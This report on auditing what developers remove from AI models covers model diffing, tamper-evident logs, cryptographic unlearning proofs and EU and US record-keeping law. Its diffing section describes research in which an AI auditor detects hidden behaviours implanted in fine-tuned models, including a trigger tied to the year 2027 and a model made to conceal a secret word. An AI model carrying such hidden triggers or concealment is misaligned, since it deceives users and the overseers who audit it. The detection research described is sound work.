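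A positive result also shows only that some unlearning took place. To learn what was unlearned, an investigator would need something like the attack by Deepak and colleagues, which examined the weights to pick out the forgotten question from a list. They warn that such inferences could reveal a developer's internal policies, but that is the information someone checking a removal log needs.

### Comparing two versions

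Model diffing means comparing a changed model with the one it came from. The auditor doesn't have to guess what a clean version would look like, but still has to find the subject that changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an exercise in which teams had to uncover 52 biases hidden in a model's training, and some teams failed even after tens of hours.

One technique makes small changes easier to see by exaggerating them. Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a score. If $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are a word's scores in the two versions, the auditor generates text with

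$$z=z_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}})$$

If an update raised a word's score by 0.5, it multiplied the word's odds against an unaffected word by about 1.6. With $\alpha=4$, the total rise is 2.5 and the factor is about 12. Behaviour that would appear once in hundreds of answers may then appear in many of them. An auditor looking for a removal could make $\alpha$ negative to favour the words that the update suppressed.

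Shone and Dunlap, whose November 2026 study found that most unlearning methods hide knowledge, also measured how much this kind of access helps an auditor. They used 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. 凤凰网 reports that 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. Some adapters implanted false facts, and others made the model assume the user was a particular gender. One group made a model give hints about a secret word but never say it, even when someone guessed it.

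The auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which received a folder for each adapter and no description of the training. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set. When it could see only the model's outputs, it identified the hidden behaviour 40% of the time. When it could also push the model further in the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, it succeeded 61% of the time. Readings from individual neurons raised this to 75%.

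The auditor reads a neuron with a tool called the J-lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the J-lens describes an internal signal by the words that a small increase in the signal would make the model more likely to output. One neuron in a Llama model, for instance, responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In a model trained to write malicious code, the J-lens turned up the words "secretly" and "trick".

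The best example of what the neuron readings add is an adapter that made a model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in an answer. The auditor still identified it in all three attempts when using them.

Even with every tool, the auditor still missed 25% of the altered models. The test included only altered models, so it does not measure how often the auditor would accuse an innocent developer. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded its own side of the exercise by comparing the findings with descriptions of the training, which no outsider would have for a secret removal. Most of the adapters added a behaviour, and an erased fact might be harder to find than an implanted one because the new model may have no active neuron that points to it.

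Outsiders may be able to detect an undisclosed removal if they have access to the earlier version of the model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that uses the outputs of both versions to extract deleted training data, even when the developer retrained the model from scratch without that data.

### What each kind of access would reveal

If a developer made a model forget a drug's side effect because the manufacturer asked, a patients' group that suspected this could learn different things depending on its access to the model.

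| Access | What the group could find | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | The chatbot omits this side effect but lists those of similar drugs, or the app omits it and the programming interface does not | Whether the model ever knew about the side effect |
| Weights of one version | Suppressed knowledge that comes back, or marks of a familiar editing or unlearning method | A thorough removal, data filtering, or a method nobody has studied |
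| Two versions | That answers about the drug changed between them, and how | Whether the change was deliberate or a side effect of other training |

None of this would reveal the manufacturer's request, but it could give the group a well-founded question to put to the developer.

Users of most commercial chatbots are in the top row, but they can roughly compare versions by saving answers. If the group asked the same 200 questions about drug safety every month and kept the replies, it could show that a warning had disappeared and roughly when. Matthew Aid detected removals at the US National Archives in much the same way, using copies he had made years earlier. But the group would have to choose its questions before it knew which warning would disappear.

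## What can a tamper-evident log prove?

A patients' group that notices a missing drug warning still needs the developer's records to learn what happened. Cryptography offers inexpensive ways to keep the developer from rewriting those records undetected. Proving that the records were true when written is much harder, partly because of how training works.

### Two routes to the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that nobody can prove from a model's weights that it has unlearned a record, because training with the record and training without it can lead to the same weights. Their reasoning has four steps:

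1. Training programs usually process records in batches. At each step, the program works out how each record in the batch would change the weights, then applies only the average of these changes.
2. Different batches can have almost the same average. A batch that includes a record and a batch that leaves it out can therefore change the weights in almost the same way.
3. If a substitute exists for every batch that included the record, someone could have trained the finished model without it.
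4. Suppose unlearning means reaching weights that the model could have had without the record. A developer can then leave the model untouched and claim success.

Large batches make good substitutes more likely, because averages over many records vary less. Write $\mu$ for the average change over all possible records, $\sigma^2$ for how much single records vary around it, and $\bar g$ for the average change from a random batch of $b$ records. Then

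$$P\big(\lVert \bar g-\mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big)\le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If $\sigma^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the mean of a batch of 1,000 records has at most a 10% chance of differing from $\mu$ by 0.1 or more. For a batch of 10,000, the chance is at most 1%. If two batch means are each less than 0.1 from $\mu$, they are less than 0.2 from each other.

Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back, the builder can return an unused identical brick and leave the castle as it is. Similarly, if two newspapers ran nearly the same report of the accountant Marsh's bankruptcy and he asked a developer to remove only one, the developer could leave the model unchanged.

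A record of the training run doesn't prove that a developer unlearned something either. In proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the batch used at each step, so that a verifier can repeat a step and compare the result. The scheme's inventors designed it to catch people who steal a finished model and have no such record. A developer who falsely claims to have unlearned something already has the true record, and only needs to replace the batches that included the data it claims to have deleted.

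### How good the substitutes are

The proof shows that some datasets have substitutes, but not that a developer can find one for a given record and model. Thudi and colleagues searched for substitutes using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images and kept the one that best reproduced a training step. The distance between the resulting weights and the original ones was about $10^{-6}$.

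Whether that is close enough depends on how much error the verifier allows. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much two honest runs of the same step can differ. They differ because computers round numbers as they add them, and a graphics card doesn't always add them in the same order. For a digit-reading network of the same kind, the difference was about $10^{-8}$ on one type of card and $10^{-7}$ between two types. Replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the honest one at ordinary precision. Replacing only one record in a large batch produced an error between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the honest one. A verifier who knows the honest error would catch most forgeries of this kind.

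Choosing the limit is difficult. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who allows an error of $10^{-8}$ and uses a newer graphics card than the developer did. Results from the two cards can differ by as much as $10^{-6}$, so the verifier rejects an honest developer. A verifier who raised the limit to $10^{-6}$ might accept substitutes as good as those Thudi and colleagues found. Forgery was also easiest in a coarse number format that speeds up training, where some single-record forgeries were as close as honest repetition. If the developer keeps the original hardware and software and turns off a setting that varies the order of addition, a repeated step matches exactly, so the verifier need not allow any error.

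*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that, under certain assumptions about the data, picking records at random would almost never produce a substitute unless the data had been engineered for that purpose. This is only partly reassuring, because the developer controls the data.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only unlearning claim a developer can have audited is that it used a particular procedure, one designed for outsiders to inspect. Their argument is convincing for single records but much less so for whole subjects. If a developer claims to have removed virology from a model, a tester can refute the claim by getting the model to explain virology. The argument is also less alarming for Marsh than it looks, because if the model would have been the same without his record, it can't reveal much that only his record contained. But if the developer never retrained the model without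 his record, a log entry saying that it had would still be false.

### A chain of three removals

Evidence about the procedure has to come from records, so it matters whether a developer can change them afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by giving each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code.

The invented log below uses a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Each new code is found by adding the number of texts removed to the previous code, squaring the sum and keeping the last three digits.

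| Entry | Texts removed | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Methods for enhancing viruses, March 3 | 412 | (0 + 412)² = 169,744 | 744 |
| 2. A drug's side effects, June 9 | 57 | (744 + 57)² = 641,601 | 601 |
| 3. Private individuals, September 2 | 130 | (601 + 130)² = 534,361 | 361 |

In December the developer changes 57 to 7 to make the drug removal look smaller. The second entry's code should now be 001, because (744 + 7)² is 564,001. But the developer calculated the third entry's code from the old one, 601. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 161 for the third entry instead of 361, and can trace the mismatch back to the second entry.

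It is easy to change an entry without changing this toy code. For example, replacing 57 with 1,057 leaves the code at 601. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which computes a 256-bit code from all the characters in the entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 code.

However, a developer who controls the whole log can change the second entry and recalculate every later code, leaving no mismatches. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Someone outside the company who has kept the number 361 can detect either change. A developer therefore needs to regularly publish the latest code or deposit it with an auditor, which reveals nothing about the entries.

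### A working log for language models

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, built such a chain into the software that trains a language model. Whenever the weights change, the software records an identifier, the time, a description of the update and a hash of the change in the weights. The description can include the type of update, a label for the data and the compliance reason, so it could also hold the fields that archives use. The new code is

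$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1}\,\|\,H(m_t\,\|\,d_t\,\|\,t)\big)$$

where $H$ is SHA-256, $m_t$ is the description, $d_t$ is the hash of the weight change, $t$ is the time and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text end to end.

Li and colleagues tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, which they trained to predict film ratings by changing only small add-on layers. Logging 1,000 steps lengthened training from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds, or 5.7%. The log was 0.61 megabytes, and checking it took about 0.04 seconds. Hashing the changes to the add-on layers took nearly all the extra time, so a developer who changes every weight in a large model would have far more to hash at each step.

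The researchers then tampered with the log by deleting entries, reordering them or corrupting a code. The checker caught all 20 attempts of each kind. A careful forger would also recalculate the later codes, but none of these attempts involved that. The published checking procedure doesn't compare the last code with an outside copy. The certificate an auditor signs after a successful check could serve as that copy, because it includes the latest code.

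A log can be intact even when the removal it records is incomplete. Li and colleagues made a model unlearn a tenth of its training ratings. Its accuracy on those ratings fell from 53% to 24%, about the same as for a model retrained without them. But a membership inference test scored 0.59 on the unlearned model, compared with 0.54 on the retrained one (0.5 is chance), so the removal was incomplete. The log was perfectly consistent, and the scores were nearly identical with logging turned off.

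The system also assumes that the developer carries out its updates honestly but might later want to hide something. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a developer from training a model in private and then writing a complete, consistent and false history for it. An auditor needs saved versions of the model to compare the logged weight changes with the real ones, but the system assumes that auditors don't have access to the weights, so they can establish only that the log is consistent with itself.

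### Proving that a procedure ran

Cryptographic proofs let a developer show that a program ran correctly on certain data without revealing the data. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) used these proofs to design a system in which users don't have to trust the developer's account.

The developer first publishes hashes that commit it to a specific model and training dataset. After each update, it proves that it produced the new model from the old one using the agreed procedure. It also keeps an append-only list of deleted records and proves after each update that none of them are in the training data. Anyone who asked for a deletion also gets proof that their record is on the list. Together these proofs stop the developer from deleting a record in March and quietly restoring it in June, which a single proof in March could not do.

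The proofs take a great deal of computing. Proving the training took about four and a half minutes for a simple statistical model trained on 100 records, and 24 minutes for a neural network with four hidden neurons. Such proofs are far from feasible for the full training run of a large language model. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to optimise the proving step, and later systems may be faster.

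The proof also shows only that the developer followed a procedure, not that the procedure removed the knowledge. Proving the removal of ten records took almost five minutes when the developer retrained the model, but only 53 seconds when it used a form of gradient ascent, which tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Developers who chose the method that was fastest to prove would often choose a weak one and still produce a valid proof.

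Eisenhofer and colleagues leave two other problems unsolved. A developer could restore a deleted record under a new identifier, and an auditor would struggle to tell this apart from another customer honestly supplying the same information. The developer could also prove everything about one model while answering customers with another. Other researchers have worked on proving which model produced an answer, but a developer would need to combine both kinds of proof.

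### Valid proofs that mislead

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer can pass verification while the model keeps much of what it learned from the deleted data. They considered two kinds of check. In one, data owners plant marked records and later test whether the marks still affect the model. In the other, the developer supplies a record of retraining that a verifier can repeat.

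Their main method passes both. The developer does retrain without the deleted records, but chooses what the model learns from the remaining data so that the model ends up close to where it was. Because every recorded step happened, the comparison with honest rounding errors that Suliman and colleagues recommend shows no discrepancy. Even a verifier who allows no error would accept the record.

The method depends on the developer's freedom to choose the batches. If someone else fixed the order of the data before retraining began, the developer would lose most of that freedom. The system by Eisenhofer and colleagues could include such a rule, since its public settings can contain the random numbers that determine the order. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a later cryptographic proof system, proposes defences against the two published ways of finding substitute data.

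No such rule would help Marsh if another newspaper's report of his bankruptcy stayed in the training data. The developer could prove that it had removed the article he complained about, and the model could still reveal his bankruptcy. Proofs about records are most useful when one record is the only source of a fact, as with a customer's private messages.

### Four things a reader might want to know

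Suppose a log has this entry: "June 9. Warnings about a drug's side effects removed from the weights, because a journal retracted the study behind them." A reader could have four doubts. Someone might have changed the entry since June. The removal might not have happened, or might not have worked. The developer might have removed other knowledge without logging it. Or the manufacturer might have requested the removal, and the developer used the retraction as a pretext.

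| Tool | Is the entry unaltered? | Is it true? | Is the log complete? | Is the reason sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with the latest code held outside | Yes | No evidence | Shows only that no logged entry has disappeared | No evidence |
| Training record that a verifier can repeat | Only if chained | Partly; a developer can forge steps or choose data to mislead | Covers only the run it describes | No evidence |
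| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Yes for the procedure, no for its effect | Covers updates within the system, not a model trained outside it | No evidence |
| Published hash of every released model | Fixes the weights, not the words of the entry | No evidence | Shows a change of weights that has no entry | No evidence |

Testing the model mainly helps check whether an entry is true, since a test can show that a supposed removal had no effect. None of the tools in the table can show whether the reason for a removal is good, but a hash chain can at least establish when the reason was recorded. If the developer deposited the code for the June entry that week, it can't replace the explanation in December after a newspaper has asked about the manufacturer. A reviewer could then check whether the journal had retracted the study by June 9.

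### Looking for missing entries

A tamper-evident log is weakest at proving completeness, because a developer can leave out changes it wants to hide. The developer could address this by publishing a hash of every model it releases and logging every change to the weights, including those that remove no knowledge. Each entry would give the model's hash before and after the change. If the log leads from version A to version B but the developer has released version C, someone changed the weights without logging it.

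Logging everything need not take much storage or computing time. At the sizes Li and colleagues measured, a million entries would take up about 611 megabytes, and a computer could check the chain in about 40 seconds. Auditors would not need to read most of the entries.

This would work best for models that people can download, because anyone could hash their copy and compare the result with the published hash. That check would have exposed PoisonGPT, the altered copy of EleutherAI's model, but not an edit that EleutherAI itself had made before release.

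Users of a commercial chatbot receive only answers, so they can't hash the model's weights. An auditor would have to do it on the company's servers and verify that those servers were the ones answering customers. The company would also have to publish a separate hash for each compressed version, because rounding the weights changes the hash completely. Filters, hidden instructions and search tools are outside the weights and would need separate hashes.

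A developer could log the removal of the drug warning as "routine fine-tuning" even with a complete set of hashes. The entry would still help an auditor by identifying two versions of the model to compare and a date to ask about. But a large developer makes many routine changes, and testing each one for an unknown removal would be slow and unreliable.

Filtering before training causes a similar problem. The first version of a model has no earlier version to compare it with, so the log would have to start with the training data. A developer could publish hashes of the dataset from before and after filtering, which would let an auditor with access to the data confirm later which texts the developer had dropped.

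Li and colleagues suggest several ways to make it harder to invent an entire history, including trusted time-stamping services and hardware attestation of the log. If a developer had to deposit the latest code every day during training, it could no longer make up a history after the model was finished. It could still leave a second, secret training run out of the log, as long as nobody checked which model customers were using.

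Website security offers a better example of how to keep a log complete. Companies that issue security certificates for websites enter them in public logs under a system called Certificate Transparency, which Eisenhofer and colleagues mention as a way to record added data. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack evidence of logging, so issuers have a strong reason to log everything. Cloud companies that host other developers' models could likewise refuse to run any version whose hash was missing from a public log. This would not affect developers that run their own models on their own servers.

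### Models that keep their facts in a database

Knowledge removal would be much easier to log for models that store few facts in their weights. A limited memory language model learns during training to look facts up in an external database and insert them into its answers. Each fact is a row with three parts, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C.". To make the model forget a fact, the developer deletes its row, and the log can record exactly which row was deleted.

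*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) tested whether deleted facts really disappear. Raeesi and Roed asked a model with 382 million weights about each fact under three conditions: with the full database, after deleting the fact and its known aliases, and after the same deletion with the database switched off. A right answer in the last condition must come from the weights or from a guess. They tested 12,228 deletions, using six phrasings of the questions and 13 databases, 12 of which they built.

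With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases (about 13). This is much better than the results of most unlearning methods, and it supports the claim that the weights hold few of these facts.

The model still got more of the deleted facts right with the database on. It answered correctly for 0.7% of them using the database it was released with, and for 13.6% using databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with other routes to the same answers. For example, after they deleted the row giving the capital of the United States, the model used another row that listed Washington, D.C., as the government's seat.

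The 13.6% looks small partly because the model answered only about a third of the questions in those databases correctly before any deletion. It still gave roughly two-fifths as many right answers afterwards. One software setting probably made the leakage worse by returning the closest row even when no row was similar enough to the question. A system that returned nothing in that case might leak less, but it might also answer fewer ordinary questions.

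These results come from one small model and simple facts in English. The test databases had only 100 to 240 facts per version, whereas the released one has 54.6 million. Larger models may also store more facts in their weights despite the training.

A log is easier to check with this design than with ordinary models. An auditor can compare two versions of the database, get a readable list of missing rows, and match each one to a log entry. A published hash of each version would stop the developer from substituting a different database for the audit.

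The log entry for a deleted row could still mislead, since it would be true even if the model found the same answer elsewhere. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting any row whose meaning is close enough to that of the deleted one. This would leave the model fewer other places to find the answer, but it could also remove facts nobody asked to delete, such as the country's largest city, so those rows would need log entries too.

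## What does the law require to be recorded?

No law discussed here makes a developer publish a list of what it removed from a model. Several do require part of such a record, though usually only regulators can see it. If a developer in Europe removes information about the accountant Marsh's bankruptcy from a model at his request, it must be able to show a regulator that it handled the request lawfully. Data-protection law does not apply if the developer removes a drug's side effect at the manufacturer's request, because a side effect is not information about a person.

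### Erasure under European data-protection law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a model's training data, that is usually the developer.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased on certain grounds, for example if they have withdrawn their consent or the controller used the data unlawfully. This right has exceptions for freedom of expression, archiving in the public interest and legal claims. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected, which would suit someone like Brian Hood, who ChatGPT falsely said had been in prison.

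Marsh's case is harder, because his bankruptcy was real and newspapers reported it. The nearest precedent is the *Google Spain* case of 2014, in which a man wanted Google to stop linking to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could have the links removed even though the newspaper could keep the notices online.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it complies with the regulation's principles. Article 30 requires a written record of processing activities, including the purposes, the categories of data and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasing each category. These time limits form a simple retention schedule for whole categories of data. Neither article requires a log of the erasures actually carried out, but a careful developer would keep one because it would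 struggle to demonstrate compliance without it. The controller must show its Article 30 record to the regulator on request but does not have to publish it.

The controller must normally tell Marsh within a month what it has done about his request. Under Article 19 it must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Marsh asks, it must tell him who those recipients are. The controller does not have to notify the model's ordinary users, and notifying other people can be unlawful. In 2020 Sweden's regulator fined Google partly for telling website owners which links it had removed and who had asked.

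### When the data are in the weights

All this assumes that a model contains personal data. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether that is so. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain training subjects' personal data from it, either by extracting the data directly or by asking the model questions. Regulators may expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can use than of one that only a company's employees can use.

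The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, so a developer that says it has removed all personal data is also claiming an exemption from the law. The EDPB requires developers to support this claim. If a regulator has read the documentation and still cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The opinion lists documents that regulators should ideally look for, including risk assessments, the web addresses of training sources, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. The list does not include a log of removals. The closest item covers measures taken at any stage of the model's life to reduce the personal data in it or check that none remained. Unlearning would fit there, but a developer could describe its unlearning method in general terms without listing any of the times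 it was used.

The EDPB's opinion mentions unlearning only as an optional measure. Many developers justify training on personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The opinion suggests that developers could strengthen their case by letting people report that a model has repeated their data, along with the steps to reproduce it, so that the developer can look for a suitable unlearning technique. It also suggests output filters. The opinion does not say whether unlearning or output filters would satisfy a request under Article 17.

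Regulators disagree with some scholars about whether a person can demand full retraining. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen et al., 2026), a survey of the law and the technical research, reports that the French regulator CNIL accepts that a developer may in principle refuse an erasure request because retraining is so expensive. Juliussen and colleagues argued in 2023 that people are entitled to full retraining because it was the only method with a proven guarantee. CNIL's view probably matters more in practice, since CNIL decides which French cases to pursue, but a court could reject that view.

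CNIL thinks that developers generally cannot identify a particular person within a model. The GDPR lets a controller refuse a request if it can show that it cannot identify the requester. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this rule would be a dangerous loophole. It would also reward developers for not studying their models, because those that had studied them least would have the strongest grounds for refusing.

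Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the draft, a developer that found sensitive data in a model, such as information about health or religion, would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the model from using the data in its answers or disclosing them. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the developer had removed the data or blocked the output.

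Regulators can also order a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data to erase that data. Where that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate.

### Models built on other models

Suppose a developer releases a model that knows about Marsh's bankruptcy. A lender fine-tunes a copy to assess loan applicants. A software firm then combines the lender's version with another model and sells the result to landlords. When Marsh complains, the original developer retrains its model without the newspaper reports. The lender and the landlords still have models built from the old weights, so Marsh may be refused a flat because of information the developer has truthfully recorded as erased.

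Grasshoff and colleagues call such derived versions "models in the dark". Marsh has no way of knowing that the landlords' model exists. The developer may not know either, because companies in these supply chains typically know only the firms they deal with directly.

What the developer owes depends on how it distributed the model:

- If it kept the model on its own servers, it has only one copy to update.
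- If it gave the model to particular companies, Article 19 requires it to notify them, within reason. CNIL would also have it send them an updated model and, if necessary, bind them by contract to use only the new version.
- If it published the model, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the erasure request, given the available technology and the cost. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models over a billion times, so informing everyone is practically impossible.

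The last duty covers erasure but not correction. If Hood persuaded the developer of a public model to correct the false claim about his past, the developer would have no equivalent duty to tell the people who had downloaded the uncorrected version.

Even a prompt notice may achieve little, because a lender that swaps in the new weights would lose its own training and have to repeat it. Giving recipients both versions also makes it easier for anyone to work out what the developer removed. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, like those in ordinary software, but note that large downloads and weak enforcement would limit its use. They base their argument on the rules and other research, and do not trace a real erasure through a supply chain.

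If the notice included the hashes of the old and new versions, the lender could check, without learning Marsh's name, whether it had built on the old one. The GDPR requires a notice to recipients but does not require it to include the hashes.

### What the AI Act's forms leave out

The EU's AI Act regulates AI as a product, so it can cover a drug's side effects as well as Marsh. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. The documentation must describe how they cleaned and filtered the data. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", it must also describe adaptations such as fine-tuning. Providers of free and open-source models outside this class don't have to keep the technical documentation, although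 their models are the easiest for other people to build on.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a standard documentation form. It has fields for the main stages of training, the reasons for key design choices, and how the provider processed the data and looked for unsuitable sources. It has no field for knowledge removed after training. A provider could mention unlearning under the stages of training, but a phrase as vague as "further training for safety" would probably be enough. But the Code has providers update the form when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years, so a regulator could compare versions.

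The Commission's template for the public summary is narrower. It has a section on how the provider kept illegal content out of the training data or removed it. The provider does not have to include lawful material it chose to drop, such as warnings about a drug.

The Code's chapter on safety and security comes much closer to requiring a record of removals, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. Its examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, filtering answers, and training a model to refuse some requests or answer them unhelpfully. Companies that sign the chapter must describe the measures they use in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A developer that removed virology knowledge would therefore probably have to tell the AI Office, while the public would get a summary at most. A removal made for a customer's benefit is not a safety measure,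 so it would not belong in the report.

Some researchers would like the law to encourage unlearning. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies six ways unlearning could help companies comply with the AI Act. Unlearning could improve accuracy, reduce bias, protect confidential training data, undo the effects of data that an attacker planted, prevent other harmful answers, and stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works.

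Marino and colleagues also found it unclear whether a company that corrects faulty data behind a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must also remove the old data's effect from the model. They assume that a developer who trained on a book whose owner had opted out cannot remedy the breach by unlearning the book later, but they want lawmakers to settle the point.

The technical gaps are at least as serious. Developers often cannot find all the data responsible for a fault, and removing only some of it can make matters worse. Unlearning only removes information, so it cannot correct a bias caused by missing data. It can also create new bias or lower accuracy, so a removal made to meet one duty could breach another. Marino and colleagues ask lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply. If lawmakers did so without also requiring a record of removals, developers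 would have more reason to remove knowledge, and outsiders would be no better able to find out what was removed.

### Models that American governments own

NARA's guidance applies federal disposal rules to an agency's own AI models as well as to paperwork about using AI. It does not mention weights, but a model is useless without them, so the sensible reading is that they are part of the record.

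The general schedules, which give all agencies standing permission to dispose of common types of record, cover software written in-house and files on how an agency designed and tested an AI system. They do not cover data that an agency keeps only to train AI. To destroy such a dataset, an agency needs its own schedule, which the public can normally comment on. If the agency instead made the model unlearn the data, it could argue that it had only updated its software.

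Agencies may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency could try to classify the checkpoint from before a removal as intermediary and delete it the same day, a case NARA does not address but should.

State guidance comes closer to a log of changes. The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025) suggest that state and local agencies keep "change files" on their AI systems, documenting deleted or replaced data sources, changes to language models, rewritten prompts and corrections for bias. An agency would keep the file for seven years after shutting down a system that, for example, decides who gets medical benefits, but for one year if the system could at worst inconvenience people.

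These periods are examples, and agencies agree their actual schedules with the state. When an agency destroys its change file, the state's records database permanently keeps an entry for the destruction. A historian could therefore learn that a file about changes to the model had existed, but not what the changes were.

Most agencies will license their models from a company, as the New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services expects. A clerk can record that the agency moved to a new version of a commercial model, but can record what the vendor removed from it only if the vendor discloses it. An agency could require that disclosure in its contract, and since governments are large customers, such terms might achieve more than the guidelines.

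### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy whole models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad in a Columbia University law review, reports that the company also had to document the deletion under the FTC's oversight. In 2022 the makers of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to destroy any models derived from children's data, report regularly on their compliance and pay $1.5 million.

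These orders come closer to the archival model than any other rule here. An outside body authorizes the destruction and publishes its reasons, and the company must prove to that body that it complied. But the orders bind only companies that have already been caught, and they destroy models instead of changing them. Critics consider destroying a model excessive when only a tiny part of its training data was unlawful.

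Hutson and colleagues want regulators to use unlearning as a more precise remedy that is backed by better evidence. An order could require a company to retrain only the affected part of a model, using a method that gives the same weights each time so that an auditor could repeat the retraining. The company would log the weights before and after retraining, together with an "unlearning manifest" and the rules of any output filter. An order that relied on filters would have to state that they control what the model says and do not count as deletion. This is probably the most detailed proposal for a legally enforceable removal record, but it requires the model to be designed for such retraining from the start.

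Hutson and colleagues also argue that an order should reach every model derived from the one at fault. They cite Everalbum as confirmation, but that order covered models the company had built from photographs, not models that other firms had built from its models. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a better precedent because it required the company to tell third parties to delete the images from its face-recognition system and any algorithms they had developed with those images.

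### California's partial records

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. California's privacy law lets consumers have a business delete personal information it collected from them, and a 2024 amendment clarifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. The law would give Marsh little help because it excludes publicly available information, such as court records.

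The record-keeping rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) are more specific than the GDPR's. A business must keep a record of each consumer request and its response for at least 24 months. A business that handles the data of ten million or more consumers a year must also publish how many deletion requests it received, granted and denied. These totals do not distinguish between database deletions and changes to a model, so they would not show whether the business had ever altered a model's weights.

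Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. They must do so again when they substantially modify a system, which can include retraining or fine-tuning it. Since many unlearning methods train the model on the forget set, one could argue that the developer must describe that set too, though the law's drafters probably did not have this in mind.

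California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect the same month, applies an archival practice to safety documents. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it withheld, give as much of its justification as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The same rules could apply to a developer that withholds part of a removal record.

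| Law or guidance | Must anyone remove knowledge? | What must they record? | Whom must they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, after a valid request about personal data, though cost may justify refusal | Enough to demonstrate compliance; no set log entry | The person who asked and, within limits, recipients of the data or model |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not directly; unlearning is one way to reduce a risk | How they filtered data and trained the model; safety measures for the most powerful models | Mainly regulators; the public gets a summary of training data |
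| US federal records law | No | A schedule for disposing of an agency's own model, but nothing specific on altering it | The National Archives, and the public when an agency proposes its own schedule |
| New Jersey guidelines | No | A suggested file of changes to the system | Nobody outside government |
| FTC orders | Yes, usually whole models, by the company named | Proof of deletion | The FTC, and sometimes third parties |
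| California privacy law | Yes, for information collected from the consumer, with exceptions | Each request and response, for 24 months | The consumer and firms that received the data; large businesses publish totals |
| California training-data law | No | Whether and why they cleaned or modified the data | The public |

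## Who could contest a removal, and what remedy would they have?

People with reason to contest a removal, such as patients whose chatbot no longer mentions a side effect, usually can't see the paperwork on it or make anyone reconsider. A regulator can have all the paperwork and still see no reason to question the removal. For removals from AI models, European and Californian privacy laws give standing, the right to bring a complaint, mainly to people who want their own data erased. Search engines and social networks have dealt with objections to removals for years, and their experience gives some idea of what objectors could expect.

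### Who has something to lose

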